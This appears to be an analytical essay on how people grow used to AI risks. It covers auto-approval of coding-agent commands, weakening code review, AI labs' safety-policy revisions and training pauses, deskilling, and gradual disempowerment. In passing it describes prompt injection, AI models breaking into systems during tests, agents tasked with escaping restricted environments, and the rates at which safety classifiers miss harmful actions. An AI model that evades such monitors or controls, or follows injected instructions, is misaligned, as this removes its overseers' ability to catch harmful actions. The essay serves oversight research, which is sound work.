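Users may be relying more on automatic approval because they have grown complacent and stopped looking, since nothing has gone wrong so far. The agent may also have earned their trust by succeeding hundreds of times while they watched. Or they may have changed how they monitor it, letting it run and stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic favors this last explanation because interruptions rose along with automatic approvals.

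The interruptions are weaker evidence of scrutiny than they seem. A new user can refuse an action at the prompt, but someone who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt to stop it. Interruptions would therefore rise as people turned the prompts off, even if they objected only as often as before. Many interruptions also had little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 that Anthropic had Claude classify, 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because users had enough help to continue alone.

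Some evidence supports the view that people scrutinize AI systems less because the systems have earned more trust. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of times people stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If people stepped in less because the agent failed less, the drop was justified.

The comparison by experience also compares different people. It covers only those who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged at least about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to approve everything from the start. To find out whether experience changes how people behave, Anthropic would need to follow the same users from their first session to their 750th.

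### How many dangerous commands people catch

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to approve some commands automatically, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Users approved 97% of the permission prompts that did appear.

An approval rate of 97% does not by itself show that people are careless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, so they may be examining the plan and then approving the individual steps with little scrutiny.

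A controlled test is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

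The drop within a session looks like acclimatization, and it happens far faster than the years it takes people to get used to unusual weather. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue". Part of the drop may come from a change in which testers remained at later prompts, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users might catch more.

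The test shows a loss of attention but doesn't establish that anyone's standard changed. Most testers would presumably have refused the same command if they had been shown it by itself and asked whether it was safe. They had a procedure for catching danger, as did the engineers who reviewed the shuttle's seals, but many of them evidently didn't read their evidence closely, whereas the engineers did.

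Anthropic responded by removing most of the prompts. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on several of its plans have started in "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier checks each action. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved and allowed six that a tester had stopped. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps too.

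On these figures, the new default is a justified revision, because it replaced a check that mostly failed with one that mostly worked. But Anthropic, which ran the comparison, also benefits from the new default. It reports that business customers who adopt auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The classifier still let through 116 dangerous commands, and people who no longer see prompts are less likely to notice such a mistake. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves.

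### Code review under a mandate to double output

Software teams usually submit a change as a "pull request", which a colleague checks before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this process at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

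| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that people approved without comment | 50% | 50% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Over roughly the same period, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. If the shares and the volume start from the same months, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to 99 for every 100 pull requests at the start. The number that received a written comment from a person also rose, by about two-thirds, so human reviewers were doing more work in total but covering a smaller share of the output.

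The cause seems to have been a lack of capacity, and reviewers may care about quality as much as ever. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, and handled the extra load mainly by approving more without comment.

In practice, however, the company did accept less human review. Whether this was justified depends on how many faults the AI reviewers catch. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also note that this measure misses many defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. Management had defined success as the number of merged pull requests per engineer, which reflected the faster output but not the reduction in human review.

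Publicly available projects show a smaller change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects at 224 organizations. Another person formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable use of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

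The review rate for pull requests from people who run whole fleets of AI agents fell from about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30%. These people were already working with less review than others in early 2024, so AI might explain the later drop of 20 points or more, but not their lower starting rate.

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said that AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up. The paper warns that the volume of work can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped review. It also quotes the software company StrongDM, which instructs its AI agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". StrongDM chose that rule openly, so it is not an example of gradual drift.

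### Whether companies take a lack of attacks as proof of safety

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea of normalization of deviance to AI companies. His main example was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an AI system will read. According to the summary in daily.dev's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, he argued that vendors acknowledge this weakness but release vulnerable products under competitive pressure, and that people mistake the absence of successful attacks for robust security. Willison (2025) shares the worry in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* and asks whether anyone will care before an attack causes serious economic harm.

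The reasoning is sound, but it is only an analogy. As with the shuttle's 24 safe flights, a clean record is weak evidence of safety, and it is weaker still if few attackers have tried. To show that a company had lowered its standard, Rehberger would need a case in which the company removed a safeguard and gave its clean record as the reason.

Anthropic's switch to auto mode is not such a case, because the company had the system tested by attacking it. It commissioned an outside firm, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the formula used for the safe flights would put the highest plausible success rate at 0.4%. But ten runs of the same scenario are not independent, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises that limit to about 4%. The firm also designed its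 attacks against an older Claude model, and an attacker who studied the current one might do better.

Anthropic also published failures from a separate test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, in which the classifier missed 12% of harmful actions at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These results don't show how other vendors behave, and Anthropic chose which ones to publish. Rehberger describes a plausible way for standards to fall, but these tests show no such decline.

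### How Anthropic's pause pledge changed

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures could not keep up. This commitment applied regardless of what competitors did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the pledge as a commitment to pause development and deployment.

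Anthropic removed that commitment on February 24, 2026. Since then, it has promised to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model, or if all such competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. This was the largest of several revisions listed in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Date | What Anthropic loosened | What it tightened |
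|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full assessments after six months of improvements to a model, instead of three | A new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| March 2025 | It no longer promises to define the next level's tests in advance | A new threshold for help with weapons programs |
| May 2025 | Its security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | — |
| February 2026 | It no longer promises to pause regardless of competitors | Regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases |
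| April 2026 | — | A statement that it may pause in other situations too; its oversight trust can request outside review |
| July 2026 | Complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all with regular clearance | It must disclose when it removes material from a public report |

Anthropic (2026) wrote that it made the February change partly because its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models were clearly close to some of them, but tests could not establish whether the models had crossed them. The company also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that a firm might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements alone. In the policy, it argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of development.

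That last argument could justify the change if competitors would continue. Anthropic acknowledges, however, that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it gave up a commitment because of a disadvantage it only expected to face. The new policy is a weaker promise, since the company can now continue in a situation where the old text required it to stop. Whether the change makes the world safer depends on what competitors do, which is hard to predict.

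Anthropic announced the change in a single step and explained it, and people noticed immediately, so it was not a case of creeping normality. The blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

The May 2025 revision is closer to Vaughan's cycle, because Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month it first put the standard into effect. Its stated reason was that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger lay elsewhere. That may be right, but a reader who compared each version only with the previous one could easily overlook the change.

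Anthropic's published list of revisions makes it harder to forget the original standard. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) also archives the original wording of safety goals completed or substantially changed. One was to find weaknesses in Anthropic's own safeguards, which the company judged complete on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. Anyone can compare the original goal with the result, although Anthropic itself decided whether the goal had been met.

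### The pauses after the summer of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into other organizations' systems during tests, and in September a configuration error gave an OpenAI research model limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments, and it fixed the weaknesses they found.

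Training resumed on October 1, with internet access blocked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI therefore raised its standard for training, but decided for itself when it had met the new standard.

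Anthropic later postponed work on its next model, as its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company first raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training, then moved the start from November to January and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

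According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Scripps News also reports a pause in general releases, but says the company had continued to release new models in recent months. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the delay affects pre-training, usually the first stage of building a model, and that the company may extend it if progress is unsatisfactory in January.

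By the end of 2026, Anthropic was promising less than it had in 2023 but doing more than its new promises clearly required. This is closer to the extra caution that some people showed after near misses, and it doesn't fit Vaughan's cycle.

It is too early to say whether the stricter practice at AI companies will last, because it is only a few months old. The Columbia investigators doubted that NASA's renewed vigilance would last. The delay may also have hurt Anthropic less than it appears. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. A delay that let a competitor overtake Anthropic would be a better test of the stricter practice.

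Some critics think even the stricter practice falls well short. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi calls Anthropic's best efforts "woefully inadequate" and writes that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't. He judges Anthropic against what he thinks the danger requires, and a company could raise its standards every year and still not meet that requirement.

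### Whether the public has become less concerned

Public concern about AI has not fallen as its use has spread. Pew Research Center has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally, and it reports answers in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

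| Year | More concerned, all adults | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More excited, all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 9% |

The wording has not changed since December 2022. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) notes that the 2021 version referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave examples. The 2026 survey covered 3,488 adults and has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the small changes among all adults since 2023 could be due to chance.

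Chatbot use grew over part of the same period, from 33% of adults in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, according to Pew figures reported in Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026). The increase is approximate because the 2024 question was worded differently and went only to people who had heard at least a little about chatbots (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). In the 2026 survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% a positive one. Many people evidently use a technology they are uneasy about, so greater use is poor evidence that they accept it.

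The youngest adults have the shortest memory of life without AI, so if generational amnesia were already at work, they should be the least concerned. They were in 2021, but their concern has since risen by 24 points and is now about the same as that of people in their thirties and forties. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. This is only an early test, because everyone in these surveys can remember life before chatbots, and a child born in 2022 will not turn 18 until 2040.

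The flat line among all adults since 2023 is harder to interpret. It could mean that people's standards have not changed and AI worries them as much as it did. But in the moving-baseline model, a steady decline would also produce a flat line. This is harder to rule out because Pew asks about the "increased use" of AI. Someone who sees AI spread at the same pace every year could give the same answer each time, even if he has come to accept all the earlier increases.

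Pew could separate the two explanations by also asking every year about one fixed use of AI, such as a system that rejects job applications without a person reading them. If concern about that system fell while overall concern stayed at about 52%, people would be getting used to what AI already does and worrying about what comes next.

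## Whether acclimatization would be stronger when public functions pass to AI systems

A programmer who has stopped checking an AI agent's commands can start again tomorrow, but a government that has let AI systems run its benefits offices for fifteen years may have no staff left who know how to do the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that societies could lose control through many such transfers, without anyone seizing power.

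Their argument depends on why governments and companies serve people. The conference version, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, distinguishes explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, from the implicit control people have had because societies needed them to function. A state funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI systems did most of the work and the state taxed AI profits instead, it would have less reason to care what people wanted, even if elections continued on schedule.

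Kulveit and colleagues say that people might not notice a gradual loss of control and organize to stop it. Their main reason is that companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more workers. People could lose that contest even if they remembered perfectly how things used to be, so this reason has little to do with getting used to change. Their point that growing prosperity could hide the loss of influence is closer to acclimatization.

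Others have added reasons for pessimism. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military systems could shrink so subtly that nobody would notice until people had given up their authority. The LessWrong essay *human empowerment in an ai society* stresses that decision-makers who refuse to replace people may lose out to competitors who do. Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, endorses the argument of Kulveit and colleagues and knows of no good solution. These arguments all concern what could happen. Considering the mechanisms of acclimatization one at a time helps to judge whether people would also become less alarmed.

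### Lost skills and lost memories

When people stop doing a job, a society can lose both the skill and the knowledge of how well they used to do it. The best-known evidence on the loss of skill comes from doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer.

In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. It ran only on randomly chosen days. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average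 of 28 years of experience.

This design can't establish that AI caused the fall, because other changes that winter could have contributed. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening program on January 1, 2022, so the centers had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower detection, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence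 of such a loss of skill.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that did not find a deskilling effect. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which is an easier measure to collect than adenomas.

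| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. But the result for the experienced doctors is compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors also had about a year and a half more practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI.

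If AI did cause the fall in the Polish study, it probably did so by making doctors less attentive, since three months is too short for the profession to lose much of its experience through retirement. The more serious possibility is that people never learn to work unaided. Neither study covers such people, because even the inexperienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial.

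The Polish figures show how a baseline could shift inside a medical trial. Before the AI arrived, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, the same doctors found them in 25.3% of examinations with the AI and 22.4% without it. Someone who saw only the later figures would credit the AI with a gain of about three points, although the AI-assisted rate was about three points lower than the doctors' original rate. Neither difference is statistically significant, so both may be due to chance. But Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that randomized trials have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

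The hospitals still had the earlier rate on file, whereas most fishing towns have no such records, so memory of past performance may survive better in offices that use AI than it did in fishing towns. Skill is harder to preserve, and Kulveit and colleagues expect societies to invest less in it as AI takes over more work. An economic model suggests that good AI could make this worse. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models decisions that require both general knowledge shared by a community and knowledge of the particular case to succeed. In the model, people who learn things for themselves also add to the shared knowledge, but once AI agents give good enough answers, people make less effort to learn and the shared knowledge shrinks.

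According to a summary from the MIT Stone Center, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in this model, but when AI agents are very accurate, the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefits. The model has a tipping point in the stock of general knowledge. The working paper is theoretical and has not been peer reviewed, and it doesn't estimate how close any real profession is to that tipping point.

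### Getting used to the benefits

Transferring work to an AI system usually gives people something they want, whereas a fishing town gets nothing in return when its fish stock declines. Someone who applies for a disability benefit may get an answer in two days instead of six weeks. She notices the speed at once, but may never need what she has lost, such as the chance to persuade an official to reconsider.

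People get used to improvements as well as to losses. If an AI system cuts the wait for an agency's answer from six weeks to two days, then after a few years people will expect an answer in two days, and a return to six weeks would feel like a cut in service. To bring back human decisions, the agency would have to impose a delay that everyone noticed, and few people would have missed the influence it restored. Fishing restrictions also require people to give up something now for a healthier sea later, but they don't usually take away a new convenience that came with the decline.

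Changed expectations could protect a transfer to AI more strongly than they protect democratic backsliding, but this depends on the service getting better. A claimant who spends an hour arguing with a chatbot has an everyday reminder of the service she used to get.

### Small transfers and clean records

Benjamin Boudreaux, interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), describes a version of the tyranny of small decisions. Each choice to delegate to AI may make perfect sense, but millions of them could add up to a situation in which "no human is really deciding anything." Hospitals, tax offices and banks would each decide only about their own work. Voters who disliked the combined result would have no single leader to remove, whereas Hungarian voters did in 2026.

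AI could also make the steps larger. A supplier can change a default for every customer overnight, as Anthropic did with auto mode. A large change on a known date gives people something definite to object to, so a government that bought one system for all its offices might face more resistance than one that let each office buy its own.

A clean record is also better evidence for some AI systems than it was for the shuttle. If a benefits system decided 100,000 claims without a serious error, and the claims were independent, the formula used for the shuttle's safe flights would put the highest plausible error rate at 0.003%, compared with 11.7% for the shuttle. Officials could soon know a lot about how their system handles ordinary claims, provided that someone checks its decisions, because otherwise a wrong refusal would count as a success when the person gives up.

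The claims are much weaker evidence about failures that affect thousands of people at once, such as a faulty software update. The relevant evidence there is the number of updates, and after two harmless ones, the same formula gives an upper limit of 78% on the chance that an update causes such a failure. An official who cites 100,000 good decisions as proof that the next update will be safe is repeating the mistake of treating warm launches as evidence about a cold one. Warning signs should therefore be easier to ignore when errors are rare and affect many people at once than when they are frequent and separate.

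### Why fast change could provoke more resistance

AI may take over public functions too quickly for people to get used to the change. Americans adjusted to unusual weather over several years. If people adjusted to a loss of influence at a similar pace, and AI took over most of an agency's work in eighteen months, they would still be comparing the new agency with the old one and, under the moving-baseline model, would object.

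Many of the effects would also be hard to miss. Caseworkers who lost their jobs would notice, and so would their neighbors. AI incidents made news in 2026 and led companies to pause training. Young Americans have become more worried about AI since 2021. Software also keeps records that fishing fleets never kept, including who approved a decision and when.

AI could help people use those records. A local newspaper could never read 100,000 benefit decisions itself, but it might have an AI system compare this year's refusals with those of ten years ago. Kulveit and colleagues suggest better forecasting tools and AI delegates that would act on people's behalf. Such tools could show long-term changes in public services, as McClenachan's newspaper archive did for the goliath grouper, although people would need some way to check an AI system's account of what AI had changed.

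These are good reasons to doubt that the public would fail to notice a rapid transfer, but even early objections may come too late. Suppose, in the earlier model with *a* at 0.25 and *k* at 5, that an opposition needs four years to organize after people start objecting. If human influence falls by 2 points a year, people object in year 4 and the opposition is ready in year 8, after a loss of 16 points. If influence falls by 10 points a year, they object in year 1, but 50 points are gone by the time the opposition is ready. At 1 point a year, they never object. Losses in this model are therefore smallest when the decline is just fast enough to make people object.

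The four-year figure is an assumption, and a shocking change might bring people together sooner. People may also adjust faster than they do to the weather. Anthropic's testers became less careful within a single session, though perhaps only because their attention lapsed.

### A hypothetical benefits office

Suppose 400 caseworkers in a national office decide 100,000 disability claims a year, and the office hands the work to an AI system in stages.

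| Stage | Who decides | What the public notices | Mechanism most likely to weaken objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, years 1–2 | A caseworker who has read the AI system's recommendation | Slightly faster answers | Step-by-step judgement: advice seems to commit nobody to anything |
| Default, years 3–4 | The AI system, unless a caseworker changes the result within a day | Much faster answers | Accepted warning signs: officials treat falling override rates as proof of accuracy |
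| Automatic, from year 5 | The AI system, with a small team for appeals | Same-day answers and the loss of most caseworkers' jobs | Changed expectations: waiting for a person seems unreasonable |
| Automatic, from year 15 | The AI system | Nothing new | Lost memory: almost nobody in the office has ever decided a claim |

The public would probably object most in year 5, when hundreds of people lost their jobs. But much of the control may have passed to the AI system in year 3 or 4, while all the caseworkers were still employed. If the office then shrank by not replacing people who retired, there might be no dramatic event to prompt objections.

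Suppose caseworkers changed 12% of the system's recommendations in year 1 and only 2% in year 4. The system may have improved, or the caseworkers may be checking less carefully. The office could test this by secretly adding 200 wrong recommendations to the queue each year. If caseworkers caught 120 of them in the first year and 40 in the fourth, they were checking less carefully, however accurate the system had become. The office could also assign four of the original 400 caseworkers to a separate team that decides 1% of claims and never uses the AI system. This would preserve some of the skill, and the office could compare the AI system with that team instead of with people whose own work had got worse because they relied on it.

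The transfer might still be good for most claimants. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refused 5,000 people a year and the AI system wrongly refuses 3,000. Then 2,000 people a year are better off, and many of them would be right to oppose a return to the old system.

The loss of control would lie in how few people had to cooperate with an abuse of the system. Under the old system, a minister who wanted to cut off claimants in a region that had voted against him needed hundreds of caseworkers to go along with it, and some would have refused or called a journalist. With the AI system, he might need only a few engineers and an update. This weakness wouldn't affect the error rate until someone exploited it, so a public that judged the system by its results would have no reason to worry beforehand.

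### Trying to measure human influence

Papworth and colleagues' test requires an independent record of change, and none exists yet for human influence over society. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, write that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking how AI erodes human decision-making. Without such a record, a survey that found people calm about AI couldn't show whether they had got used to losing influence or hadn't lost much.

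Kulveit and colleagues propose separate indicators for each part of society. For the economy, one is the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. For politics, they suggest measuring the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. The website *Tracking AI Influence* has begun to collect such figures.

Use of AI is a poor measure of lost influence, however. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a LessWrong post, argues that many proposed measures don't separate uses that give people more power from uses that take it away. A programmer who has AI write all her code, for example, may be able to build things she couldn't before. The post suggests interviewing users and testing overseers with examples they should reject, as the benefits office did with its 200 wrong recommendations. A commenter adds that such tests miss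 institutional failures, such as when an overseer spots the problem but the organization is slow to act or afraid of liability.

Moon and Boudreaux take a more mathematical approach and ask which groups can settle a decision. They call such a group a decisive coalition. The coalition is minimal if losing any one member would leave it unable to settle the decision. The following example, which is not theirs, shows what their measures can detect. A five-member appeals panel decides by majority, so any three members form a minimal decisive coalition. The office replaces the human members with AI systems one at a time.

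| People on the panel | AI systems on the panel | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI systems only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Human control declines less steadily than a count of seats would suggest. After the first replacement, people still hold 80% of the seats but have lost six of the ten ways to decide a case by themselves. After the third, the AI systems can decide cases by themselves and people no longer can.

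People can also lose influence while the number of coalitions stays the same. Moon and Boudreaux describe "agenda control", in which AI systems shape the options that reach human decision-makers. If an AI system chose which appeals the panel heard, five people would still have all ten coalitions but much less power. At the extreme of their model, a single minimal coalition decides everything. In principle that coalition could be one human dictator, so it also matters who belongs to it.

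Other attempts differ in what they count. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but acknowledges that someone must first make a value judgment about which forms of influence matter. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) measures people's power to achieve their goals, but leaves their power to affect one another for later work. That omission matters for public functions because people govern themselves largely by influencing each other.

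The largest set of observations concerns private life. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzes real conversations with AI assistants and finds that some users treat the assistant as an authority or appear to follow its scripts for personal decisions word for word. In the user feedback data, conversations with the potential to disempower users became more common over time, though the reasons are uncertain. The study measures individuals, and a government could stop needing its citizens even if they still thought for themselves.

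Without first agreeing on one index, researchers could start recording now, for a few important functions, how often people reject an AI system's decisions, how long they have to consider each one, and whether they could do the work without the system. Some of this will be hard to reconstruct later. In 2040, a log from 2026 may show that an official approved a decision, but not whether she had time to read it.

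### When accepting AI is a change of mind

People might stop objecting because they have changed their minds for good reasons. A claimant who once insisted on a human decision may find, after ten years of quick and fair answers from an AI system, that having a human decide matters less than she thought. If researchers counted every such change as acclimatization, they would be treating the preferences of people in the 2020s as permanently correct.

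Kulveit and colleagues note that culture shapes what people want, and it was doing this long before AI, so AI's part in shaping her new preferences isn't enough to discredit them. Her change of mind is more suspect if it depends on not knowing what she gave up. Researchers could test this by showing claimants how the old office worked, including its delays and its 5,000 wrong refusals, and explaining how few people it would now take to misuse the new one. If most still preferred the AI system, their acceptance would look like a considered judgment, whereas if support fell sharply, it had probably rested on ignorance or habit.

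Even a considered judgment can turn out to be wrong, and later generations may not share it, so it matters whether people could reverse the decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic way to restore it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations check whether they could bring back human decision-making, which would require keeping the expertise to do it. The benefits office could switch off its AI system for one week a year to see whether its staff could still decide claims. If they couldn't, claimants might be happy with the system but would be unable to return to human decisions if they changed their minds.
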